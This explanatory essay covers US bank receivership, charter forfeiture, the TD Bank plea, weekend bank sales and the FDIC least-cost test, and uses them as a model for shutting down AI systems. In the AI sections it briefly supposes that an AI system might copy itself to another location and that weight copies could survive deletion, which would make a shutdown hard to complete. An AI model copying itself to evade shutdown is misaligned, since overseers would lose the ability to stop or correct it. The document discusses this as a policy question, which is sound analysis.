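# Bank receivership, orderly liquidation and living wills as a model for shutting down AI systems

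## What happens when a government closes a bank, and why compare it to shutting down an AI?

In a bank receivership, a government takes a failing bank away from its owners and managers, transfers the useful parts to someone else, and winds up the rest. The receiver is the official body that takes over the bank's property and powers to do this. In the United States, it is almost always the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a federal agency that also insures bank deposits. "Resolution" is a broader term for official action to keep a failing financial firm's essential services running while its owners and creditors bear the losses.

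The closure of United Fidelity Bank of Evansville, Indiana, followed the usual course. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and federal savings banks, closed it on the evening of Friday, November 27, 2026. Two months earlier, it had $5.9 billion in assets and $5.4 billion in deposits. First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, took over its 22 branches, which were due to start reopening on Saturday, according to Percival (2026), in *United Fidelity Shut In Biggest Bank Failure in Years*. Checks and debit cards kept working over the weekend. By Monday, depositors had automatically become First Citizens customers, and online banking and safe deposit boxes carried on as before, according to Cameron (2026), in *United Fidelity Bank Collapse*. The FDIC expects the failure to cost its insurance fund $1.83 billion.

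### Charters, runs and deposit insurance

Unlike a bakery, a bank needs a charter, the government grant that brings it into legal existence and lets it do business. The charter comes from the OCC or a state banking regulator, and whichever authority grants it typically also closes the bank, according to an older FDIC handbook on resolutions.

Banks are fragile because depositors can ask for their money today, but the bank has lent most of it out for years. Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $100 million in loans, and owes its depositors $100 million. On paper it is solvent, with $10 million to spare. Then the depositors get nervous and ask for $40 million in a week, which is called a run. The bank pays out its $10 million in cash and has to raise the other $30 million by selling loans quickly. Buyers know it is in a hurry and pay 75 cents on the dollar, so it must sell $40 million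 of loans. That leaves $60 million in loans against $60 million in deposits. The cushion is gone, although no borrower has missed a payment, and the next forced sale will make the bank insolvent.

Joining a run makes sense for each depositor, because people at the front of the line get all their money and people at the back have to wait for the liquidation. According to the FDIC handbook's chapter on receivers, depositors in liquidations between 1921 and 1930 got back on average 62 percent of their money at state-chartered banks and 58 percent at federally chartered ones.

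Runs also spread. According to the FDIC's history of deposit insurance, banks that were short of cash in the early 1930s cut lending and sold assets, which pushed prices down and left other banks even shorter of cash. Even accepting help could start a run. Congress ordered the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency that lent to struggling banks, to publish its borrowers' names from August 1932. The public saw being on the list as a sign of weakness, and many banks stopped borrowing.

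It is less clear how many sound banks failed because of runs. According to the FDIC's *The 1930's*, runs often brought down banks that might otherwise have survived. But Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, a law review article on the resolution of large banks, cites a study of 37,000 banks by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, which found that most failures were predictable from worsening finances. Both accounts can be true, because depositors have most reason to run from a weak bank, and the run then determines when it fails. A government can plan a closure more easily if it can predict the failure.

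Deposit insurance reduces the incentive to join a bank run. The FDIC guarantees deposits up to a limit, now $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per category of account ownership. It pays from a fund financed by bank premiums and can borrow from the Treasury if the fund runs out (Carpenter and Contino, 2023, *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*). Depositors under the limit gain nothing by withdrawing before others, but those over it still have a reason to, which mattered a good deal in the bank failures of 2023.

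### Why a bank does not go through bankruptcy

An ordinary company that cannot pay its debts usually files for bankruptcy itself. The filing immediately stops its creditors from collecting. In a liquidation, a court appoints a trustee, who meets the creditors, sells the assets and pays claims in order of priority. In a reorganization, the company stays in business while creditors vote on a plan and a judge confirms it. Zhang notes that either process can take years.

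Freezing creditors' claims is unpleasant but often bearable for a furniture maker's suppliers. A bank's main creditors are its depositors, who need their money for rent and payroll. If they expect a freeze, they will rush to withdraw it at the first hint of trouble, so a slow procedure makes failures more frequent as well as more painful. Zhang adds that a sudden closure also does local harm by destroying relationships between loan officers and borrowers, because the officers know things about borrowers' reputations and reliability that are never written down.

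Congress therefore keeps banks out of the Bankruptcy Code and gives the FDIC a job much like a bankruptcy trustee's, but without most of the limits. A trustee can object to a creditor's claim, but the court decides it. The FDIC as receiver decides claims itself, and a creditor who disagrees can sue afterwards. The FDIC can also move a failed bank's assets and deposits to another bank without the consent of any court, other agency, or party to a contract, and courts may not issue an injunction to stop it. The trustee does have one advantage, which is that bankruptcy halts lawsuits automatically. The receiver has to ask the court for a halt, which the court must grant for up to 90 days.

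Having a receiver does not by itself make a bank closure quick. National banks had receivers long before the FDIC was created in 1933, yet between 1865 and 1933 a federal liquidation took about six years on average, and at least one took 21. Depositors ranked alongside other creditors and got nothing until the receiver had sold the assets. In the 1920s experienced receivers were in short supply, and there were complaints that officials handed out the appointments as political favors, to people who then stretched out the work and collected large commissions. The FDIC brought money to pay insured depositors promptly. As receiver, it also had its own reason to finish the liquidation, because after paying those depositors it takes over their claims and is usually the largest creditor.

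### Three acts behind one word

When news reports say regulators "closed" a bank, the word covers three acts: taking away its charter, appointing a receiver, and winding up what is left.

Regulators can terminate a bank's charter and appoint the FDIC as receiver in an evening. Zhang describes both powers as belonging to the same officials, and neither requires a trial beforehand. Under the *National Bank Receivership Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1876 and later amended, the Comptroller may appoint a receiver for a national bank "without prior notice or hearings." The bank then has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove the receiver. Regulators can close small institutions the same way as large ones. On July 10, 2026, the OCC (2026) appointed the FDIC as receiver for Kentland Federal Savings and Loan Association, which had about $3.7 million in assets, and announced it the same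 day.

Appointing a receiver does not abolish a bank, though people tend to assume it does because decisions about the charter and the receiver usually come on the same evening. In *Bank of Bethel v. Pahquioque*, decided in 1871, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a national bank in receivership kept its corporate existence and that a creditor could still sue it. The bank had lost control of its property but was still a legal person. The difference is between stopping, which suspends an activity and leaves room to resume it, and ending, which removes the entity or its legal authority for good. A bank's customers see the business stop under its old name on a Friday, but the legal person can exist for years afterward.

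Winding up a failed bank takes years. The buyer rarely wants everything, so the receiver keeps the unsold loans, the buildings and the lawsuits. It has 180 days to rule on each creditor's claim, and a creditor whose claim it rejects has 60 days to go to court. The receiver has up to six years to bring its own contract claims. Carpenter and Contino report that the FDIC will not close the receiverships of the three large banks that failed in 2023 until it has liquidated everything the buyers didn't take.

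If a national bank's creditors are all paid in full, which is unusual, the 1876 law requires a shareholders' meeting, with thirty days' notice in a local newspaper. The shareholders vote on whether the receiver or an agent they elect should finish winding up the bank. An agent must post a bond and account to a federal district court. This process wasn't designed to be fast, and it doesn't need to be, provided the depositors got their money at the start.

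### How often it happens

About nine thousand banks, a third of the industry, failed in the four years before Congress created the FDIC. That figure is approximate because the yearly counts in the FDIC's history total 9,096 suspensions for 1930 through 1933, and some of the suspended banks later reopened. Zhang counts 3,520 failures since then, with only five calendar years without one. Three of the four largest came in 2023. Duster (2026) reported in *Federal regulators close United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure since 2024* that United Fidelity's failure was the seventh of 2026.

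The law developed in stages in response to these failures. Congress established a lasting system of national bank charters in 1864, passed the receivership statute in 1876, and created the FDIC in 1933. In 1991 it required regulators to close banks whose capital had fallen too low, and required the FDIC to choose the resolution that costs its insurance fund least. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act made whole financial companies eligible for FDIC receivership and required the largest ones to write plans for their own failure, known as living wills.

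### What "shutting down an AI" can mean

A bank is an artificial legal person, and millions of people depend on a large one. A government can close such a bank quickly, following a plan, while most of those people lose little. Some people ask whether a government could do the same with a widely used AI system.

If hospitals, firms and public offices ran their daily work through one AI system, switching it off without a replacement would hurt them much as a frozen bank hurts its depositors, and even a rumor of the shutdown could start a scramble. Bank regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, which makes the comparison attractive.

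AI systems also differ from banks. An AI system has no charter that an official could revoke, and no insurance fund protects its users. A dollar at First Citizens is worth the same as a dollar at United Fidelity, but two AI models may do the same job differently enough that switching between them breaks what people have built. A bank also acts only through its staff and computers, and it cannot copy itself to another building as an AI system might, so changing the locks works when the FDIC takes possession of the premises.

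How well the comparison holds depends heavily on what "shutting down" means, and people use the phrase for at least four different things.

The mildest way to shut down an AI system is to suspend the service. The operator stops answering requests but keeps the system intact on its computers and can turn it back on. The closest parallel in banking is the bank holiday of March 1933, when President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for what he announced as four days. He then extended the closure, and officials let banks reopen from March 13 as they certified them. About 4,000 never reopened, some because of trouble that came before the holiday. The suspension was reversible for most banks, and it gave officials time to decide which ones could resume.

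Retiring a model means withdrawing it for good and moving its users to another, though the operator may keep a stored copy. This resembles a purchase and assumption, in which the receiver sells a failed bank's assets to a healthy bank, which also takes on the deposits. According to Zhang's figures, about 71 percent of bank failures since 1933 ended in some version of this sale. The bank's customers keep their service under a new name, but a retired model's replacement may be less like what its users had.

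Deleting the weights goes much further. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Deleting every copy destroys the model, and the closest equivalent in banking is permanently terminating a bank's charter. But a charter exists only as a grant from an official, so the official can revoke all of it at once. Weights are a file that can be copied, and deleting one copy takes moments but leaves the others intact. Finding the others could take as long as winding up a bank, and even then no one could be certain that every copy was gone.

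The last meaning is dissolving the company that runs the system. This is the most similar to closing a bank, because an AI company is a legal person with creditors, contracts and property, and the authorities could take away its right to operate, put it into receivership and wind it up. Yet its AI might survive all three steps, because the weights would be among the company's most valuable assets. When the FDIC acts as receiver for a failed bank, the law requires it to get as much as it can for the bank's assets. A receiver with the same duty toward an AI company would try to sell the weights to the highest bidder. Bank resolution closes the firm but keeps its services running, whereas a government that feared the AI system itself would want to shut down the system, even if the company survived.

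## Who can end a bank, and on what grounds?

An American bank can lose its business in several ways besides a Friday-evening closure. Congress wrote separate procedures for punishing a bank that has broken the law and for closing one that is failing. Punishment has to wait for a court or a hearing, and by late 2024 regulators had never used the charter penalty for money laundering. Regulators can close a failing bank without a hearing, and they do so in most years. These are the main routes, with their section numbers in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, which contains the federal banking laws.

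| Route | Who decides | Ground | What comes first | What the bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General forfeiture, 93(a) | A federal court, when the Comptroller sues | Directors knowingly broke national banking law or let staff break it | A court judgment | All rights under its charter |
| Forfeiture after a conviction, 93(d) | The Comptroller | Conviction for money laundering or certain reporting offenses | The conviction, then a hearing | All rights under its charter |
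| Receiver for a national bank, 191 | The Comptroller | Any of 13 listed grounds, or fewer than five directors | Nothing | Control of its property and business |
| FDIC appoints itself, 1821(c)(10) | The FDIC's board | Any of the 13 grounds, plus a threat to the insurance fund | Consultation with other regulators | Control of its property and business |
| End of deposit insurance, 1818(a) | The FDIC's board | Unsafe practices or condition, or a violation of law | Notices and a hearing | Insurance, and then usually its business |

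### Taking the charter as a punishment

The oldest way to end a national bank dates from the National Bank Act of 1864. Under the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter* (section 93), a national bank forfeits its "rights, privileges, and franchises" if its directors knowingly break the national banking laws or knowingly let their staff break them. The Comptroller must sue, and a federal court must find the violation, before anyone can declare the bank dissolved. Directors who took part are personally liable for the damage to the bank, its shareholders and anyone else.

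Zhang's point that regulators can terminate a charter without a trial is a fair description of closing a failing bank, but not of charter forfeiture as a penalty.

For most violations, the Comptroller has a much easier remedy in the same section, a daily fine. The limit is $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation. If a bank knowingly breaks the rules and knowingly or recklessly causes a large loss or makes a large gain, the limit rises to $1 million a day or 1 percent of its assets, whichever is less. The bank gets a hearing if it asks for one within 20 days.

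Congress added the second forfeiture route in 1992, after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a global bank that allegedly served Saddam Hussein, Manuel Noriega and the Medellín drug cartel. If a court convicts a national bank of money laundering under section 1956 or 1957 of the federal criminal code, the Attorney General must notify the Comptroller in writing. The Comptroller "shall" then schedule a hearing and send the bank a notice of intention to terminate its charter rights. The Comptroller "may" do the same after certain convictions under the laws on anti-money-laundering programs and cash reports.

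The law requires only the notice and the hearing. The Comptroller then judges whether to revoke the bank's charter, and must consider five factors. The first four are how far senior executives knew of the crime or took part, whether the bank had policies meant to prevent it, how fully the bank cooperated with investigators, and what controls it has added since. The fifth is how far losing the bank would threaten the local community's access to deposits and credit, so a guilty bank can keep its charter because its customers need it.

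### Closing a bank without a hearing

The Comptroller's power to appoint a receiver "without prior notice or hearings" was narrower before Congress rewrote the law in 1991. Until then, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Appointment of receiver for a national bank*, the Comptroller could appoint one only if a court had declared the bank's charter forfeited, a creditor had won a judgment that stayed unpaid for 30 days, or the Comptroller had examined the bank and concluded that it was insolvent. Congress replaced these with a long list of grounds that does not include forfeiture.

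Section 1821(c)(5) of the U.S. Code now lists thirteen grounds for appointing a receiver for an insured bank. Several are financial. A receiver can be appointed if the bank owes more than it owns, if it will probably be unable to meet withdrawals, or if its losses are likely to use up nearly all its capital with no reasonable prospect of recovery without government help. Having too little capital is also a ground, in some cases only if the bank has failed to produce or carry out an acceptable plan to rebuild it. Only the first of these grounds is insolvency in the strict sense, so a bank can meet any of the others while its assets still exceed its debts.

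Other grounds concern how the bank is run. The Comptroller can act if unlawful or unsafe practices have drained the bank's assets or earnings, or are likely to make it insolvent, weaken it or seriously harm its depositors. An "unsafe or unsound condition" is enough by itself, as is willfully violating a final cease-and-desist order, a regulator's formal command to stop a practice. The Comptroller can also act if the bank hides its books or refuses to show them to an examiner, without having to prove anything about its finances. A similar ground would be useful for AI companies, because an official who cannot inspect a system cannot show that it is dangerous.

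Two grounds for closing a bank are that it has lost its deposit insurance and that its own board or shareholders consent. Congress made consent easier by protecting directors who agree in good faith from lawsuits by shareholders and creditors.

The last ground is a conviction for one of the money-laundering or reporting offenses in section 93(d), once the Attorney General has given written notice. A convicted bank is entitled to a hearing before the Comptroller takes its charter, but the same conviction allows the Comptroller to appoint a receiver without one. The bank would nominally keep its charter, but the receiver could sell its business. The law would therefore allow the Comptroller to close a solvent bank in an evening for a crime, but never requires the Comptroller to do so.

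Regulators can also appoint a conservator, who takes control of a bank to restore it to sound condition, on the same grounds. They can appoint a receiver for a national bank with fewer than five directors even if none of the thirteen grounds applies.

### State regulators and the FDIC

State regulators normally close the banks they charter, but federal officials can also step in. If a state has closed an insured bank and one of the thirteen grounds applies, the FDIC can appoint itself receiver. If a state bank has too little capital, its federal regulator can appoint the FDIC as receiver after consulting the state supervisor.

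The FDIC's board has the broadest power. It can appoint the FDIC as receiver of any insured bank, state or national, if one of the thirteen grounds applies and the appointment is necessary to prevent or reduce a loss to the insurance fund. The board must consult the bank's other regulators first, but it does not need their agreement. This arrangement makes sense because the authority that chartered a bank may be slow to admit that the bank has failed, and the insurance fund covers the losses caused by the delay.

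The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance, which takes much longer. The law, which the Federal Reserve reprints under *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*, allows this if the bank has engaged in unsafe practices, is in an unsafe condition, or has violated a law, an order or a written agreement with the FDIC. For a national bank, the FDIC first notifies the Comptroller so that the bank has a chance to correct the problem. At least 30 days later, or sooner if the Comptroller agrees, the FDIC can send the bank a statement of charges and set a hearing for at least 30 days after that. The board can order the insurance to end only after the hearing and written findings, and the bank can then challenge the order in court.

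Even then, money already in depositors' accounts stays insured, less any withdrawals, for between six months and two years, as the board decides. New deposits are uninsured from the start, and the bank must tell its depositors so. If the bank has no tangible capital left, the FDIC can suspend its insurance while the case continues, but it must give 10 days' notice, during which the bank can ask a court for an injunction.

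If a national bank loses its deposit insurance, the Comptroller must appoint a receiver. A state bank isn't closed automatically, but losing insurance is one of the thirteen grounds for closing it. In practice, a state bank would probably struggle to keep its customers after writing to tell them that new deposits would be uninsured.

Congress used this power to create a version of the 1992 penalty for state banks. The federal government cannot revoke a charter that a state granted, so after a money-laundering conviction the FDIC must instead start proceedings to end the bank's insurance, and the same five factors apply.

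### The penalty regulators never used

As of October 2024, no bank had lost its charter under the 1992 law, according to American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used* (2024), which describes several ways banks avoided even the hearing. HSBC, which had let more than $881 million of Mexican and Colombian drug money pass through its accounts, made a deferred prosecution agreement in 2012, as U.S. Bancorp did in 2018. Under such an agreement, a company accepts conditions and prosecutors defer the charges, so there is no conviction to trigger the charter procedure. Riggs National Bank did plead guilty in 2005 to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main law on anti-money-laundering controls, but PNC had already agreed to buy it, and the 1992 penalty does not pass to a buyer acting in good faith.

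TD Bank, N.A., the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2024. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), the bank made no substantive update to its transaction monitoring system from at least 2014 to 2022, and it left trillions of dollars of transactions unmonitored. Customers laundered about $671 million through the bank, sometimes with help from five insiders. The bank also filed 564 reports on cash transactions, covering more than $412 million, that omitted the name of a person it knew was making the transactions.

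Prosecutors charged the bank with a single count of conspiring, under section 371 of the criminal code, to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program, file inaccurate cash reports, and launder money. The bank's parent company pleaded guilty to the first two as separate offenses. But section 93(d) does not list section 371, and the parent was a holding company, not a national bank. Although the case involved every kind of crime that Congress had named, no national bank was convicted of a listed offense. For the same reason, the bank's conviction was not a ground for appointing a receiver.

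The bank paid a $500,000 fine and forfeited about $452 million, and its parent paid a penalty of about $1.43 billion. The bank also had to accept an outside monitor for three years. The plea agreement bound only the prosecutors, so the OCC could still consider receivership on wider grounds, such as an unsafe or unsound condition. Instead, it imposed a $450 million penalty and limited the bank's growth.

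In a letter to the Attorney General, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) argued that prosecutors had arranged the charges against TD to avoid a public hearing about its charter. A guilty plea to money laundering itself, she wrote, would have forced the OCC to serve notice on the bank and hold that hearing. She also argued that it made no sense to charge TD with conspiring to fail to run a proper anti-money-laundering program, because the bank itself had failed to run one.

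The Department of Justice replied in a letter on December 12, 2024, confirming that prosecutors had consulted the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and Canada's bank supervisor before settling on the charges. They had also weighed the eleven factors that federal prosecutors must consider when charging any company, including harm to shareholders, employees and the public. The department added that no U.S.-chartered bank had previously been charged with conspiring to launder money. It did not explain in the letter why prosecutors had chosen conspiracy over laundering.

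Warren's suspicion is therefore unproven but reasonable. Prosecutors had consulted the OCC, so they almost certainly knew about the charter penalty, and the plea agreement lists possible harm to innocent employees, investors and customers among the factors they considered. But the Department also cited "considerations regarding the evidence and the law," and conspiracy may have been the charge it was surest of proving. It is also unclear whether TD would have lost its charter at a hearing. Senior managers' knowledge of the failures would have counted heavily against the bank, but it had cooperated, though not fully, had started to repair its controls, and had a great many customers.

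The hearing itself may have been the bigger worry. Daniel Stipano, who spent 30 years at the OCC working on money-laundering rules and enforcement, told American Banker that a hearing would be "very disruptive" for any significant bank and might harm the wider economy. The reason is probably the risk of a run, since uninsured depositors could withdraw their money between the announcement and the hearing. The hearing is meant to protect the bank from a hasty decision, but it could destroy the bank before any decision was made. The penalty is therefore very hard to use against a large bank, and prosecutors have good reason to avoid triggering it.

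If a government scheduled a hearing on shutting down an AI system, the company's customers would look for another supplier, but unlike bank depositors, most of them would not be racing each other for a limited amount of money. A hearing beforehand might therefore do less damage than it would to a bank, at least on the customers' side, if other suppliers had room for them.

Rohit Chopra, who ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and sat on the FDIC's board, wanted to close the gap that TD had slipped through. His draft policy, *FDIC Enforcement Policy*, proposed that the FDIC use its general power over unsafe practices and violations of law to begin insurance termination proceedings against any insured bank convicted of a crime related to money laundering, even one not on the 1992 list. For a national bank like TD, that route could have led to a receiver without the OCC opening a charter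 case. The accompanying *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors* said that proceedings could also end in a milder outcome, such as a ban on new insured accounts. Chopra noted that a bank's "size or clout" is not among the factors Congress listed. The list doesn't mention size, but the fifth factor lets officials consider the loss to a bank's community, which tends to be greater when the bank is larger.

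Warren tried again in 2026 with a far smaller bank, United Texas Bank in Dallas. In an August 6 letter to the OCC and the Federal Reserve, she questioned their decision to let the bank change charters while it was under a cease-and-desist order over its money-laundering controls (Sanneh 2026, *Warren presses OCC to revoke United Texas Bank charter*). A cease-and-desist order is not a conviction, so section 93(d) did not require the OCC to act. By September 4 the Federal Reserve had ended its enforcement action, according to Campbell (2026), *Fed ends enforcement action against United Texas Bank*.

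## How is a bank closed over a weekend?

United Fidelity's branches carried the First Citizens name by the morning after the bank closed, according to *A $5.9 Billion Bank Failed on Black Friday* (Ehsan, 2026). Regulators can hand over a bank that quickly because they do most of the work before the closing. The whole process takes 90 days or less, according to the current edition of the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* (February 2025). An older edition gives 90 to 100 days.

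### The weeks of preparation

The process starts when the chartering authority tells the FDIC that a bank may fail. If bad loans are using up the bank's capital, regulators can usually see the failure coming. The law generally gives them 90 days to close a bank once its tangible equity has fallen to 2 percent of its assets or less. Tangible equity is what the owners would have left after the bank paid its debts, excluding assets like goodwill that can't be sold separately. A run or a fraud leaves far less time. The FDIC's *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a history of the failures of 2008 to 2013, lists runs and fraud as the usual reasons for closing a bank with very little preparation.

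FDIC staff go to the bank and collect its records, including the ledger, loan files, deposit accounts, leases and details of its computer systems. They also meet the directors, explain what will happen, and ask them to let outside bidders inspect the bank. The directors are still in charge and are often trying to raise capital or find a buyer themselves. If they succeed, the FDIC drops its plans.

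The FDIC keeps these preparations secret because news of them could start a run. Examiners visit banks often, so a few more officials in the building need not alarm anyone. If officials had no routine access to an AI company, their arrival would reveal their plans.

The FDIC next needs to know what the bank's assets are worth. It usually hires outside specialists, who sort the assets into groups, such as home loans and commercial property loans, and examine a sample from each. They estimate what the sampled assets would sell for now and how much the FDIC would lose if it held them to maturity and collected as much as it could. They then apply these estimates to all the bank's assets.

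Meanwhile, the FDIC draws up a list of possible buyers, most of them healthy banks. It considers their size, capital, location and supervisory ratings, and asks each one's regulators for permission to invite it to bid. If the failing bank is minority-owned and the schedule allows, the FDIC invites only other minority-owned banks for the first two weeks.

Bidders who sign a confidentiality agreement can enter a virtual data room, a secure website with the bank's financial records, the bidding rules and drafts of the sale contract. The FDIC removes customers' personal details and gives every bidder the same information. If there is no time to scan paper loan files, the FDIC may bring several bidders to the bank to read them.

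Bidders submit sealed bids, ideally one or two weeks before the closing. A bank normally offers one price for the assets, usually below their book value, and a premium for the deposits. Deposits are debts to the depositors, but banks pay to take them on because they are often a cheap source of funds and the depositors may also want a mortgage. A bank can bid for all the deposits or only the insured ones, and it can submit several bids. Smaller banks can also bid together and divide the failing bank among themselves.

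The FDIC works out which bid would cost its insurance fund least, checks with the winning bidder's regulator, and gets its own board's approval. The buyer signs the contract before the bank closes, so by Friday afternoon the only thing missing is a seller with the legal power to complete the sale.

### From Friday to Monday

Officials usually close a bank on a Friday so that they have two days to work before most customers need it again. According to the FDIC's history, the legal steps follow a fixed order. The chartering authority revokes the charter, closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The whole bank goes into receivership, and the receiver then transfers the assets and deposits included in the sale to the buyer. Because the buyer deals with the receiver, the bank's owners cannot refuse the sale.

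FDIC staff take possession of the premises, records and loans. They post notices at the branches and online, and notify the other banks that handle payments for the failed one. The closing team spends much of the weekend on bookkeeping. With help from the bank's employees, it records every transaction up to the closing, makes sure the accounts balance, and divides the balance sheet between the buyer and the receivership. On Monday, the buyer owes the depositors their money, though the employees and branches may be the same.

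The receivership continues after the weekend with everything the buyer did not take, which always includes certain assets, such as legal claims against the bank's former directors and officers. Creditors other than depositors have at least 90 days from the closing to file their claims, and lawsuits against the bank continue against the receiver after any pause. If the receiver does not rule on a claim within the 180 days allowed, the law treats the claim as rejected, and the creditor can go to court. The buyer and the FDIC spend up to a year correcting the weekend's figures, and the buyer can return some assets, such as loans found to be based on forged documents.

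### The powers that make it quick

As receiver, the FDIC takes over the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. It can decide to sell the bank on its own, and no other government agency can direct it. Selling an ordinary company can require a board decision and a shareholder vote, with time for the losing side to object.

The FDIC's power to transfer property without anyone's consent saves even more time. A bank may have contracts with thousands of borrowers, as well as landlords and software suppliers, and some of these may forbid a transfer without permission. Asking everyone for permission would take months, and each could demand something in return. As receiver, the FDIC can move the contracts to the buyer in one transaction.

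Many business contracts let one party cancel if the other becomes insolvent or goes into receivership, but a bank's receiver can ignore such clauses and keep the contract in force. Even if the bank has already broken the contract, the other party generally can't cancel it or seize the bank's property for 90 days, though this period is much shorter for derivatives. An AI company that rents its computing power would need similar protection during a handover, because its service would stop if the supplier cut it off.

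The receiver may repudiate a burdensome contract, meaning that it refuses to perform it any further, if doing so would help to wind up the bank in an orderly way. It must decide within a reasonable time, generally 180 days. Suppose a bank had promised to sponsor a football stadium for ten years and failed after two. If the receiver repudiated the deal, the stadium's owner could claim its direct losses, measured at the date of the receiver's appointment, but not the profits it expected from the other eight years. The claim would rank with those of the bank's general creditors, who typically get nothing.

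Another rule lets buyers rely on the bank's files. An agreement that is not properly documented in the bank's records does not bind the FDIC. If a loan officer privately told a borrower not to worry about the last two payments, the borrower still owes them. This can be harsh on people who trusted the bank. But bidders have only a few weeks, or less, to value thousands of loans, and they would offer less if any borrower might later claim an unrecorded promise.

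These powers work largely by preventing people from delaying the closure. The people affected keep a claim for money, which the receiver considers afterwards. This arrangement is easier to justify when money can make up for most of their losses.

### Sale, payoff or bridge bank

The FDIC can sell a failed bank, pay off its insured depositors, or run it for a while through a bridge bank.

A sale is normally a purchase and assumption. In the basic version, the buyer takes on the deposits and acquires little besides cash and easily traded securities. The receiver keeps most of the loans and pays the buyer enough cash to cover the difference between the deposits and the assets acquired. In a whole-bank sale, the buyer takes nearly everything at a discount. The FDIC can also promise to share future losses on certain loans, which helps when nobody can tell what those loans are worth. In the crisis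 that began in 2008, buyers under such agreements bore 20 percent or more of the losses and the FDIC bore the rest.

The FDIC prefers quick sales partly because of its experience in the 1980s and early 1990s, when it dealt with more than 1,600 bank failures and kept many of the assets. Managing them was expensive, and borrowers pressed the FDIC for easier terms. Investors put off buying similar assets because they expected the government to sell its holdings later and push prices down. The agency concluded that it should sell assets when a bank closes or soon after, even in a poor market.

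The FDIC falls back on a deposit payoff when no one bids, when every bid would cost more than liquidation, or when there is no time to arrange anything else. It pays insured depositors up to the limit, generally on the next business day, and then liquidates the bank. These depositors must find another bank for their salaries and automatic payments. The FDIC can make the switch easier by opening a Deposit Insurance National Bank, a temporary bank with limited powers and no capital. The law allows such a bank to run for two years, but most have lasted only 30 to 45 days. Uninsured depositors wait for the liquidation, although the FDIC can advance them part of what it expects to recover.

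The FDIC uses a bridge bank when a failed bank, usually a large or complicated one, is worth keeping open but can't be sold in time. The OCC charters a new national bank, which takes over the failed bank's business. The FDIC removes the old directors and the executives who contributed to the failure, and appoints replacements. A bridge bank can last two years, plus up to three one-year extensions.

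But customers can leave at any time. Travis Hill, who now chairs the FDIC, compared a bridge bank to a "melting ice cube" in a speech, *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025). His examples included IndyMac, a California lender that failed in 2008. Depositors withdrew almost $3 billion in the first two weeks after the FDIC moved its business to a new institution. Hill therefore regards a weekend sale as the best outcome, and a short period of FDIC operation as the backup. However, a rushed sale can also destroy value if bidders have no time to find out what they are buying. A bridge bank gives them that time, so the choice depends on how quickly customers are leaving and how long bidders need to assess the bank.

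### The least-cost test

The FDIC must choose the option that costs its insurance fund the least, a rule known as the least-cost test. Before 1991, it weighed several goals when deciding what to do with a troubled bank. In the 1980s, regulators often let weak banks stay open, which in many cases increased the eventual losses, and the FDIC sometimes gave them money to keep going (Congressional Research Service, *Bank Failures*, 2026). Congress responded with the least-cost test in 1991. Officials can set it aside only by invoking the systemic risk exception, when a failure threatens the financial system.

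To apply the test, the FDIC has to know the order in which claims are paid. The receiver's expenses and creditors with collateral come first, followed by depositors. If the FDIC has paid the insured depositors, it takes their place and shares whatever is available with the uninsured depositors, in proportion to what each is owed. General creditors, such as suppliers, get nothing until all the depositors' claims are met. Holders of subordinated debt come next, and shareholders last.

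This example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, and ignores expenses. A bank has 900 of deposits, 800 insured and 100 uninsured, and 50 of other debts. Its assets would fetch 780 in liquidation.

In a payoff, the FDIC pays the insured depositors 800. It then holds 800 of the 900 in deposit claims, so it recovers that share of the proceeds:

800/900 × 780 = 693.3

The fund loses 800 − 693.3 = 106.7. The uninsured depositors get the remaining 86.7 and lose 13.3, and the other creditors lose all 50.

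Now suppose a buyer offers to take all the deposits and all the assets. It values the whole business at 850, more than the liquidation value, because it expects many of the customers to stay. With 900 of deposits to take on, it needs 50 from the FDIC to break even. A payoff would cost the FDIC 106.7, so the sale is the better option. The uninsured depositors lose nothing, even though they had no legal right to full protection.

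The sale costs the fund 900 minus the buyer's valuation, so it beats the payoff only if the buyer values the business at more than 793.3. At 790, the FDIC would have to choose the payoff, although the sale would preserve 10 more in total. The test counts only the fund's losses, and in a sale of all the deposits the fund would also have to cover the 13.3 that uninsured depositors would lose in a payoff.

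A bid for the insured deposits alone can cost the FDIC even less. Suppose the buyer again values the business at 850. In effect, it pays the receivership 850 for the assets, and the FDIC pays it 800 to take on the insured deposits. The FDIC then recovers 800/900 of the 850, or 755.6, and loses 44.4. The uninsured depositors lose the other 5.6.

| Option | Insurance fund loses | Uninsured depositors lose | Other creditors lose | Total loss |
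|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 106.7 | 13.3 | 50 | 170 |
| Sale with all deposits, valued at 850 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Sale with insured deposits only, valued at 850 | 44.4 | 5.6 | 50 | 100 |

If the FDIC received both of these bids, it would have to accept the one that excludes the uninsured depositors, because that would save its fund 5.6. In practice, a buyer might pay less for a bank without its largest depositors, who are often its business customers. If losing them reduced the buyer's valuation below 843.75, the bid for all the deposits would win again.

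The full calculation also includes expenses, possible legal losses and the time value of money. Even the least costly option can be very expensive. The FDIC's expected loss on United Fidelity is about 31 percent of the assets the bank reported two months before it failed. It was the costliest failure since First Republic in 2023, according to *Feds shut down $6B bank in largest financial shuttering in 3 years* (McGreevy, 2026). If the FDIC applied the test correctly, every other available option would have cost the fund more.

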